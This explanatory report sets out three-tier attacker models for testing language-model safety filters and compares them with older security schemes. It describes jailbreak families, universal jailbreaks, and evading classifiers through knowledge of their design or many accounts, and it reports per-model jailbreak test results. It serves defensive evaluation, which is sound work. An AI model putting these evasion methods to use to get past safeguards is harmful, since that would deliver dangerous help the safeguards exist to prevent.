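# Three-tier attacker models for language model safety: opportunistic, determined and adaptive attackers

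## What the three tiers mean

An attacker model describes who might try to defeat a system's protections and by what means. Security engineers have used attacker models for decades, and developers of large language models need them too, because some people try to get language models to help with things the developers forbid, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. A three-tier attacker model sorts these people by what they do into opportunistic, determined and adaptive attackers.

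Suppose a chatbot has a safety filter, a program that reads each message and blocks requests for help with building a weapon. An opportunistic attacker pastes in a prompt from a forum, gets a refusal, tries one more and leaves. A determined attacker spends a week rewriting the request in hundreds of ways, opens a new account when the provider closes the old one, and builds on the wordings that get partial answers. An adaptive attacker has read the developer's description of the filter, knows which features raise a message's score, and writes a request that lacks them. The filter might stop the opportunistic attacker every time but hardly ever stop the adaptive one.

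An opportunistic attacker reuses an attack that others have published, makes few attempts, and gives up or moves to another target when it fails. A determined attacker spends time and money on many varied attempts and learns from the model's answers, but does not know how the defence works. An adaptive attacker knows or has inferred how the defence works and builds the attack against it.

Because the tiers describe conduct, a person can move between them. Someone who probes a filter long enough to infer its rule, and then designs attacks around that rule, has become adaptive. Determined and adaptive attackers are the easiest to confuse, because both change their attacks as they go. A determined attacker does so in reaction to the model's answers, while an adaptive attacker works from an understanding of the defence. The distinction does not depend on money, and an adaptive attacker may well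 be poor.

### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Examples include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and limiting who gets access. A safety filter is a safeguard that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it. It is often a classifier trained on examples of harmful text, and its reliance on those examples is a weakness. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that an attacker needs only a form of prompt unlike the training examples, while the defender has to keep adding new ones.

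A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. The best-known public family is called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as persona-based, because the prompt tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. An example would be a single text that gets an answer when placed in front of almost any question about chemical weapons. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, an opportunistic attacker can copy it and get the same result as a determined attacker with little effort. People who test secure chips have the same worry, and the industry body GlobalPlatform describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" in slides from 2026.

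A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes one. The attacker sends a single text prompt that recasts a harmful request in literary form, and may not continue the conversation, change the system's instructions or settings, or tailor the prompt to a particular model. Static attacks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, which makes them attractive for test suites.

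An attacker's access to a model is separate from their knowledge of its defences. An attacker with black-box access uses only public, documented interfaces, such as a chat page or a programming interface, and, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) defines it, has no model weights, source code, training data or internal infrastructure. White-box access also includes the model's internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access and can compute gradients, which show how changes to a prompt shift the model's output. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for attacks that exploit these gradients or the model's internal representations. Someone with only a chat page can still know exactly how a filter works if the developer has published a paper on it. Having a model's weights, however, doesn't reveal anything about the filter that a company runs in front of it.

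The attack success rate is the share of either harmful requests or individual attempts on which an attack succeeds. The two rates can differ greatly, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who makes 300 attempts at each request will succeed at least once on about 95% of requests (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because variations on one idea tend to fail together and an attacker who learns from the answers does better over time.

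Published rates use different bases. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports a rate of 22.6% over 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with single prompts and black-box access. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other models acting as agents in battles of up to 15 rounds, and won 108 of 945 (11.43%). The lower rate doesn't show that the agents were better defended, because one study counted single-prompt tests and the other counted battles, and the attackers' aims differed. A defender's average can also hide large variation. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the smallest share of battles overall (7.94%, against 16.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but in a targeted follow-up with 60 battles per defender, Opus lost 30 and Gemini lost 3.

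What counts as a successful attack is open to dispute. *Stop Testing Attacks* grades answers on four levels and finds that a yes-or-no success rate understates the problem because it misses partial leaks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error, in which many automated judges count any non-refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

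A success rate also doesn't measure how much an attacker had to spend or how much the success helped them. Attack cost is the money, time and skill an attacker should expect to spend before the first useful success. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, so a jailbreak that yields only what a school textbook contains gives almost no uplift. On the defender's side, a false refusal is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a drug.

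### Where such tiers come from

Computer security had attacker classes long before it had language models to protect. In 1991 Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens proposed three of them in an article on IBM's security products in the *IBM Systems Journal*. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reproduce the scheme:

- Class I, "clever outsiders", may be very intelligent but often know too little about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment at best, and tend to use a weakness that already exists.
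- Class II, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialist training and experience, good instruments, and potential access to most of the system.
- Class III, "funded organisations", can put together teams of specialists with a great deal of money behind them, analyse the system in depth, and employ class II attackers.

IBM's scheme sorts attackers by position and means, and Anderson and Kuhn's own results show a problem with this. Kuhn broke the DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor security processor that guarded keys in pay-TV systems and payment terminals. A European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn needed less than three months, using an ordinary personal computer, about $300 worth of extra parts and a student laboratory. Anderson and Kuhn rate this as a class I attack, the lowest class in IBM's scheme. In the terms used here, Kuhn was an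 adaptive attacker, because he had understood how the chip encrypts its traffic with outside memory and built his method on a flaw in that design. Equipment is also a poor way to separate attackers, because, as Anderson and Kuhn note, those with small budgets could rent time on chip-altering workstations that cost several million dollars.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, use a score instead of fixed classes. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls this score attack potential and bases it on five factors: the time an attack takes, the expertise it needs, knowledge of the product, the window of opportunity, and equipment. Scores translate into the levels Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High, with "beyond high" for anything harder. In GlobalPlatform's summary of the point scales, time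 can contribute up to 19 points, knowledge of the product up to 11, opportunity up to 10 and expertise up to 8. The factors can partly replace one another, as when an expert does in a day what would take a layman months, and three tiers cannot express this trade-off. However, the methodology concedes that the points have no mathematical proof behind them and that evaluators may need to adjust them to the technology.

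Under this method, the evaluator plays an attacker of the chosen level. At the lowest level, she looks for weaknesses only by searching public information, which is close to testing against an opportunistic attacker. The result holds only for the level tested. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, an evaluation against Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A product can therefore hold a valid certificate and still be vulnerable to stronger attackers. The research institute RAND has since proposed a five-level scale of attacker capacity for the theft of AI models.

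None of these schemes uses the labels opportunistic, determined and adaptive as a set, and no paper seems to have introduced the three together for language models. They are a convention without a standard definition, and authors who sort attackers divide them differently. Reš and colleagues, for example, sort them only by knowledge, from attackers unaware of any defence to attackers who know its exact rule.

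Papers use "adaptive" in different senses. This report follows *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which applies it to attackers who explicitly change their strategy to counter the defence. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses it more broadly, for attackers ranging from one who sees only the system's outputs to an insider with full information, so some of its "adaptive" attackers would count here as determined. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) applies the word to defences that learn from earlier interactions. Its attackers use feedback within a session to improve their next attempt, so they count here as determined.

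Even papers that define the attacker in the same way may test their defences differently. *SafeInt* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the defence and has access to the defended model. It reports attack success rates of at most 6% on the model Vicuna as judged by GPT (8% by keyword matching). These results come from running GCG and AutoDAN, two existing programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, against the defended model. This is a harder test than replaying old prompts, but a weaker one than an attack designed around SafeInt's method. Nasr objects to evaluations that rely on weak, general-purpose optimisers like these.

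### Judging a defence against a stated attacker

Attackers are sorted into tiers because a defence can be judged only against a stated attacker, a claim that the evidence on language models has to support. The idea is old. A trial version of the standard, Common Criteria (2004), already calls for a clear statement of the threats and for measures demonstrably sufficient for their purpose, and nobody can tell whether measures are sufficient until the threats are stated.

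*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) formalises this point. It treats an interaction as a pair (*q*, *a*) of a question and an answer, and the attacker tries to maximise a score *s*(*q*, *a*) that measures how well the pair serves his goal. A filter must keep answers within a safety criterion, and the right criterion depends on the attacker. Blocking a particular forbidden text is enough if the attacker wants that text, but an attacker who wants knowledge may get past the same filter by piecing it together from answers that each look safe.

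Rando and colleagues explain why defining the attacker is harder for language models than it was for image classifiers. Image researchers agreed on a bound, such as letting the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255. The bound was artificial, but it meant that every defence faced the same attacker and the results were comparable. With jailbreaks, any text may be an attack, and there is no obvious bound to set. An attacker specification is a written statement of the skill, knowledge, money, time, accounts and access that an attacker is assumed to have. It can partly make up for the missing bound, though it will never be as exact as a limit on pixel changes.

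*Composable Trust* is a partial exception. It describes a system whose design is supposed to prevent injected text from authorising an action, whoever writes the text. None of 12 attempts by adaptive attackers succeeded, including those by a fully informed insider. Twelve attempts are weak evidence, so the claim relies mainly on the accompanying proof and an exhaustive enumeration of cases. If the proof holds, the guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill. But it covers only actions. Researchers can only measure, against particular attackers, whether an injection survives into the system's ordinary answers. Most safeguards against harmful help can also only be tested this way, because "harmful" has no formal definition from which a proof could start.

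Defenders who assume too weak an attacker will trust a system until the first capable opponent breaks it, as happened to the buyers of the Dallas chip. Assuming too strong an attacker also has a drawback, which is easier to overlook. Anderson and Kuhn found that protection of the kind used for nuclear weapons would be orders of magnitude more expensive and inconvenient than even major banks would tolerate. With a language model, the loss can be in usefulness rather than money. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, as Rando and colleagues note, but it is also worthless. *Gandalf the Red* therefore models attackers and ordinary users separately, so that a defence's effect on harmless requests is measured separately.

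Excessive caution can even reduce security. One family of smartcard chips had a sensor that detected an unusually slow clock, a sign that someone was running the chip step by step to observe it. Because the clock also fluctuated whenever a card powered up, the sensor raised so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using it. Application programmers could still switch it on, but few did, so attackers could step through many of the cards undetected.

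## Specifying the attacker and choosing the tier to withstand

People can interpret the same tier label differently. One developer may picture a determined attacker as a student with a free weekend, and another as a criminal gang with rented servers and six months. If both claim that their filters stop determined attackers, nobody can compare the claims. An attacker specification replaces the label with numbers and descriptions that others can check. It also sets the test procedure, such as whether testers give up on a request after five attempts or a hundred.

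### Six attributes of an attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) provides a vocabulary for such specifications. It is a master's project at Tsinghua University about people who might use AI models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang mainly had developers of open-weight models in mind, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five levels.

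| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out the work and solves problems alone | Mastery, can innovate |
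| Organisation | One person, or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more people, institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Use of restricted facilities | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, lasting facilities | (no such level) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
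| Time | Under 24 hours | 1 day–1 week | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, while domain knowledge means knowledge of the field in which the attacker wants to do harm. Zhang separates them because domain knowledge determines how much help the attacker needs from the model. A trained virologist may want only a second opinion on a plan, but a layman needs help with steps that the virologist finds routine. Infrastructure and money are separate for a similar reason. Infrastructure is what the attacker can already use, such as a university laboratory, while money determines what else they could buy.

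The evidence behind the levels is uneven. Zhang's figures for money draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The top level rests mainly on one case, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, and Zhang calls that level preliminary. The time figures for terrorism measure how long people spent planning, while those for hacking measure how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them. Zhang admits these are different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

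A full profile takes one level from each row, in the order of the table. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has little money and can use a university laboratory. Zhang codes this person as (2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4), but describes the researcher as having hardly any experience of AI beyond consumer chat pages, which is level 1 in technical sophistication, not level 2. This error matters because someone at level 2 can run an open-weight model at home and avoid company filters entirely. It also suggests that two people could easily code the same attacker differently. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published quality checklist but did not have several people code the same attackers independently.

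Each entry in the attacker's profile should change something in the test. If the attacker has domain knowledge, the testers can receive hints that supply it, so that they don't fail at steps the real attacker would find easy. If the attacker is a group, several testers should share the work over many sessions. The attacker's money sets how much computing the testers may buy. Zhang cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they were allowed to generate more text. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate a well-funded attacker. Zhang also wants developers to fix the profile before they run the test, as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then describe an attacker whom the model happens to withstand.

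The rows for money and time cover the whole plot, including equipment, materials and travel. A group with six months and $40,000 may spend only one weekend and $100 on getting past a filter, or it may spend nearly everything on that. A specification should give both the totals and the amounts available for getting past the filter, because tests of the filter depend on the latter.

### Accounts and knowledge of the defence

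Zhang's attributes describe what someone could do with a model's help better than they describe how likely that person is to get it. For a model behind a filter, the specification also needs to include how many accounts the attacker has and what they know about the defence.

The number of accounts an attacker has matters because a provider can limit each account's requests and close accounts that look suspicious. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 failed attempts, and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with one account has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰), and an attacker with ten accounts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). In its 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft, RAND recommends limiting the number of queries made with the same credentials, but an attacker with fifty sets of credentials gets fifty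 times the limit. A specification should include how many accounts the attacker has at once, whether they can replace closed ones, and whether any has passed an identity check.

A specification should include what the attacker knows about the defence, because this knowledge separates determined from adaptive attackers. Four levels are enough for most purposes: the attacker knows only that the model refused, has read what the developer has published, has worked out the filter's rule by probing, or has the full design from a leak or an insider. The specification should list this knowledge separately from general expertise, as the Common Criteria does, because an expert new to a defence has to discover what a less skilled person may already have read.

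The attacker specification should also describe jailbreaking skill in words, because Zhang's technical scale barely measures it. The scale records the most advanced way a person can use a model, so someone who has spent years getting past models' refusals through an ordinary chat page is at level 1, the same as someone who has never tried.

### The RAND and STIX scales

RAND's five levels of "operational capacity" are the best-known alternative in AI security. RAND created them to classify thieves of model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of research know-how. Each level describes an operation roughly as capable as the one in the table, or less capable.

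| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment for cyberattacks |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
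| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

RAND pairs each level of attacker with a level of security that should stop it, which gives a company a clear target. Its budgets fit Zhang's fairly well, with shared boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million. But RAND ties the attacker's attributes together, so that more money always comes with more people, time and skill, whereas Zhang lets each attribute vary independently.

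RAND's titles for its attacker levels can mislead, and RAND warns readers that the definitions override them. Its second level is called "opportunistic", but it covers a skilled person who spends several weeks on one target, who would count as determined in the terms used here. RAND's attackers also need different skills, because they break into networks, steal credentials and bribe staff. A person who can do all that may never have tried to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot, and a jailbreaker doesn't need to break in, because the provider has already given them access as a customer.

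STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, grades attackers' skill as a separate attribute. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a section of OASIS's *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017), lists seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. "None" describes a complete novice, and "strategic" describes someone who can influence supply chains so that products arrive with weaknesses already in them. Version 2.1 has the same seven levels, and Zhang based the technical row of the taxonomy on them. They don't specify hours or a budget, so a tester who knows only that the attacker is "advanced" cannot tell when to stop. Zhang notes that the levels were intended as labels for sharing intelligence, not for calibrating tests.

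### How developers describe attackers

Several AI developers have published safety policies that specify which safeguards the company must add if a model has certain capabilities. Zhang collected every description of an attacker related to weapons or cyberattacks from the policies of twelve developers, as of 21 April 2026.

The most specific description came from Magic, a small developer of coding models, whose 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. OpenAI refers to "novice" actors, by which it means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Amazon describes a "non-subject matter expert" for weapons and, for cyberattacks, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. Microsoft equates an expert with someone who has a PhD in a related subject. Other descriptions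 are vaguer. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", Meta to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors", and the Emirati company G42 to "even a determined actor". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe the attacker at all.

Zhang asks what makes someone an expert or well-resourced, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. These gaps affect the tests because a test that allows five attempts will usually miss a dangerous answer that a model gives once in a hundred, and only a stated budget of money and time can show how many attempts are realistic. The same developers say they want realistic tests. OpenAI, for instance, aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model, but nobody outside the company can check whether it does so without knowing which attackers it means. None of the phrases Zhang quotes mentions how many accounts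 the attacker has or what they know about the safeguards.

A developer may have a fuller specification that it has not published. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, even though they cannot correct a mistake after release.

The survey covers the same twelve companies as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, but some of the policies have changed since the survey. Zhang quotes version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.3, in effect from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel weapons, the part of the policy from which several of Zhang's quotations come. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its wording should use the current text. The Future of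 Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approach, but that these frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

### Why one ladder is too few

RAND defined its levels so that each includes the capacities of all those below it. The advantage of a ladder like this is that a company that has secured itself against level 3 knows it has also dealt with levels 1 and 2, and can explain this to a regulator in one sentence. RAND concedes that the ladder simplifies attackers who differ in several ways at once.

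The simplification fails for safety filters, because resources and knowledge of the defence vary independently. A student with a laptop, one account and a $20 subscription may have read the developer's paper on its filter and understand what the classifier reacts to. She is at the bottom of RAND's scale but counts as an adaptive attacker in the three tiers, and she might get past a filter that stops a well-funded team with no knowledge of how it works. STIX similarly grades sophistication separately from resources, because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while an unskilled one may have those of an organised crime ring.

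An attacker's skill in the harmful field is separate from their tier. A microbiology professor with his own laboratory and thirty years of practice may know nothing about jailbreaks. If he pastes in two prompts from a forum, gets two refusals and gives up, he is an opportunistic attacker despite having the highest level of domain knowledge. The student is more likely to get an answer but less likely to be able to use it. Zhang quotes a similar point from Google DeepMind's policy, that the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal its weights.

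The professor can also copy any universal jailbreak that the student posts, without meeting her, so a developer who worries only about attackers like him still has to withstand attackers like her.

Combining several attributes into one number loses information about how attackers differ. One profile covers another if it is at least as high on every attribute. A safeguard that stops the higher profile should also stop the lower one, so the developer needs to test only the higher. This usually holds, although a large organisation may leave more traces than one person and be easier to catch. But in many pairs, neither profile covers the other. Zhang's second worked example is a group of five criminals after quick money, coded (3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2). The graduate researcher, coded (2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4), has more domain knowledge and more time, while the criminals are ahead on the other four attributes.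 Testing a safeguard against one therefore gives little information about how it would perform against the other. A single ladder might rate both as "moderately capable", and Zhang uses the pair to show how much information such a label leaves out.

With many attributes, nobody can test every combination. Zhang's six rows allow 12,500 profiles (5⁵ × 4), and two more attributes with four levels each would make 200,000. A developer should write down a handful of plausible attackers, drop any profile that another one covers, and test against the rest. The tier describes how an attacker deals with the defence, and the other entries record what the attacker has to work with.

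### Choosing the tier

There seems to be no standard procedure for choosing a tier. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline issued for public comment, is a useful starting point. It treats misuse risk as depending not only on the model but also on what attackers want, what they have and what holds them back. Three things then decide the tier: how severe the harm is, who gains the most uplift, and what the attacker could get elsewhere.

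Severity determines how many successes the developer can tolerate. For each tier, the developer can estimate the expected harm in a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the chance that each one succeeds and the harm from a success. The opportunistic tier usually accounts for most of the total when each success does little harm, because it has by far the most people in it. But if a success would kill thousands, even one adaptive attacker can outweigh everyone else. Estimates of the number of attackers are often not much better than guesses, since there is little evidence about real attackers, but the product still shows which tier the decision depends on.

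Uplift is greatest for people who want to do the harm, could use the answer and lack what the model supplies. Complete novices may gain the most knowledge. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices answered biosecurity questions with either several language models or internet search alone. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, that a model helps with only some of them, and that the rest may need equipment, materials and means of distribution. The greatest concern may therefore be people in the middle, who have some training and a laboratory but lack a few crucial pieces of know-how. Stronger models can shift the concern to better-resourced attackers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it could not confidently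 rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

The attacker's alternatives limit what a safeguard can achieve. If the same help is available elsewhere for $500, raising the cost of an attack from $500 to $5,000 achieves little, because the attacker will use the other source. For language models, the most important alternative is an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that such models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, and the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk.

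This argument is easy to abuse, because every developer can excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to another developer's. It is weakest for the newest models, because no downloadable model yet matches their abilities. The ceiling also depends on the attacker. A professor who only copies prompts may be unable to set up an open-weight model, so a free download may not help him.

Any public system should withstand opportunistic attackers. It should also withstand determined attackers if a success is worth weeks of work to someone with no easier way to get the same thing. It should withstand adaptive attackers if one success would do intolerable harm, or if one person's discovery would give many others the same harmful help. Researchers disagree about how far to take worst-case testing, but the case for it is strongest where both conditions hold.

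### Two worked examples

Suppose that a garden-tool shop has a website chatbot that answers questions about products and deliveries. It runs on a commercial model whose provider has its own safeguards. The opportunistic tier is the right one for this shop because a successful attack would do little harm. The worst likely outcome is a screenshot of the bot insulting a customer or promising a 90% discount, and the shop can apologise for either. The bot also provides almost no uplift, since rude poems are available anywhere and someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing by going through the shop. If 500 people a year try copied prompts, 2% of them succeed and each success costs the shop £50 in staff time, the yearly loss is £500. A filter that prevented all of these attacks would still be a bad purchase if it also refused enough ordinary questions to lose £1,000 in orders.

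The answer would change if the bot could issue vouchers. An attacker who succeeded would then gain money and could repeat the attack, so somebody might work on it for days. The shop could specify a determined attacker and test against one, but it would do better to cap vouchers at £5 and one per order, because hardly anyone would spend days trying to get so little.

The other system is a frontier model with enough knowledge of biology to help somebody grow or alter a dangerous pathogen. The harm could be enormous and irreversible, so even one successful attack may be unacceptable. Small groups with real training and access to a laboratory are among those who would gain most. If only the newest models can give the help they need, they may have no alternative for months. Such a group would be prepared to work for a long time, so the model should be able to withstand the determined tier. But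 the group could also copy a universal jailbreak from a lone adaptive attacker who has no interest in biology, so the developer needs profiles of both attackers.

The specifications below describe all three attackers. Numbered levels refer to Zhang's scales, and the figures are examples that a shop or developer would replace with its own.

| Entry | Shop: opportunistic | Frontier model: determined | Frontier model: adaptive |
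|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An embarrassing answer or a false promise | Practical help with a dangerous pathogen | A universal jailbreak for biological questions, to publish |
| Technical sophistication | Level 1, copies prompts from public pages | Level 3, can automate prompting | Level 3, with long experience of jailbreaking |
| Domain knowledge | Level 1 | Level 4, trained in microbiology | Level 2, can tell a real answer from a useless one |
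| Organisation | Level 1, one person | Level 1, three people | Level 1, one person |
| Infrastructure | Level 1, a phone | Level 2, a university laboratory | Level 1, a laptop |
| Money | Level 1, spends nothing | Level 2, $50,000 in all and $5,000 on the model | Level 1, under $1,000 |
| Time | Level 1, under an hour | Level 4, six months in all and 300 hours on the filter | Level 4, two months in all and 300 hours on the filter |
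| Accounts | 1 | 30, replaces closed ones, no identity checks passed | 5, replaces closed ones, no identity checks passed |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Only what refusals and answers reveal | Full written description of the design, without code or weights |
| Access | Public chat window | Chat page and programming interface | Chat page and programming interface |
| Gives up | After 10 attempts | After 500 attempts at each request | When the time runs out |

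The adaptive attacker in the last column has less money, fewer accounts and less knowledge of biology than the group in the middle column. If attackers were ranked by resources alone, she would rank below the group, and a developer who tested only against the higher rank would never test the filter against an attacker like her.

A specification should also list the attackers it excludes. The two profiles for the frontier model exclude employees who misuse their access, spies who steal the weights and customers whom the developer has exempted from the filter. A filter can't stop someone who has a copy of the weights, so the developer has to deal with thieves through ordinary security, for which RAND's levels are more suitable than these entries.

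Few developers will be able to imitate the specified attacker fully. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation may lack a real attacker's time, facilities or rare expertise, and that a realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. Testers should not grow a pathogen to check a chatbot's advice, for example. They should record where their test fell short of the specification. If the specification gives the attacker 300 hours and the testers had 60, the test shows only that the filter withstood 60 hours of work.

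## Testing against copied attacks

The lowest tier is the easiest to test, because the tester only has to do what an opportunistic attacker does. The tester sends harmful requests without any jailbreak, repeats each one several times, and then runs a dated snapshot of public jailbreaks exactly as published. The same run includes harmless requests, to count false refusals. If the modeled attacker gives up after ten attempts, the tester tries each request ten times.

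### Plain requests, repeated

Testing starts with harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, which give a baseline for the other results. If the model answers a tenth of these requests, a jailbreak that also succeeds on a tenth has not increased the success rate.

The testing organisation FAR.AI measured such a baseline on four commercial models, alongside a much larger search for universal jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The testers used 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half have an obvious harmful purpose, and the rest are technical questions that state no purpose but whose answers have little legitimate use. The testers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if automated checks found that at least one answer complied, was relevant, and contained at least half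 of the harmful details listed for that request.

| Model | Technical requests answered (of 180) | Openly harmful requests answered (of 180) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | Hacking |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | Explosives |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 0 | Radiological and nuclear 7, explosives 4, hacking 3, biological 1 |

All 17 answered requests were technical, so a test with only openly harmful requests would have given all four models a perfect score. When the testers asked Grok 4.5 to classify the requests, it labelled or blocked 359 of the 360 as harmful, so mistaking them for harmless does not explain its answers. The explosives results are a little less certain than the rest because the experts who reviewed the requests disagreed about whether some had legitimate uses.

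A score of zero can result from the model refusing requests or from the provider's interface rejecting them before the model generates anything. The interface rejected every request to Claude Fable 5, so the baseline tested Anthropic's outer filter and doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. Google's interface rejected nearly all the biological requests to Gemini but almost none of the others, which the model had to refuse itself. Testers should record the two kinds of refusal separately, because a copied jailbreak that gets past the filter still has to get past the model.

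Repetition matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, 25 of the 50 requests succeeded at least once, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Current commercial models are much more resistant to repeated requests, but a ten-try test will still usually miss a harmful answer that comes up once in a hundred. Such a test is enough for an attacker who stops after ten tries, but the tester learns little from it about a more persistent one. The tester should also keep the randomness setting that real users get, since turning randomness off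 would mostly produce the same answer ten times.

### A dated collection of public jailbreaks

Next, the tester takes publicly shared jailbreaks, inserts a harmful request into each, and changes nothing else. She needs to record a date for each jailbreak so that she can later separate old ones from new.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a collection of this kind from 2023 data. One source was 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They dated each jailbreak from the day its net votes peaked, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day of the period. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick whatever has the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. This is a guess about behaviour, since nobody observed what visitors pasted into chatbots, but it is a better guess than giving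 a forgotten prompt the same weight as one that thousands of people are sharing.

Public collections also need cleaning. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the JailbreakHub dataset and found that only about a third were reusable jailbreaks. The rest included stories written for a single purpose, harmless text, and instructions for the human reader. Leaving these in makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, because the tester counts prompts that were not attacks as failed attacks.

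### Harmless requests in the same run

A filter that blocks everything would pass all the tests described so far. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models (language models used as safety filters) on both harmful and harmless prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B blocked 82.0% of the harmful prompts and let 91.2% of the harmless ones through. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B let 97.3% of the harmless prompts through but blocked only 21.8% of the harmful ones.

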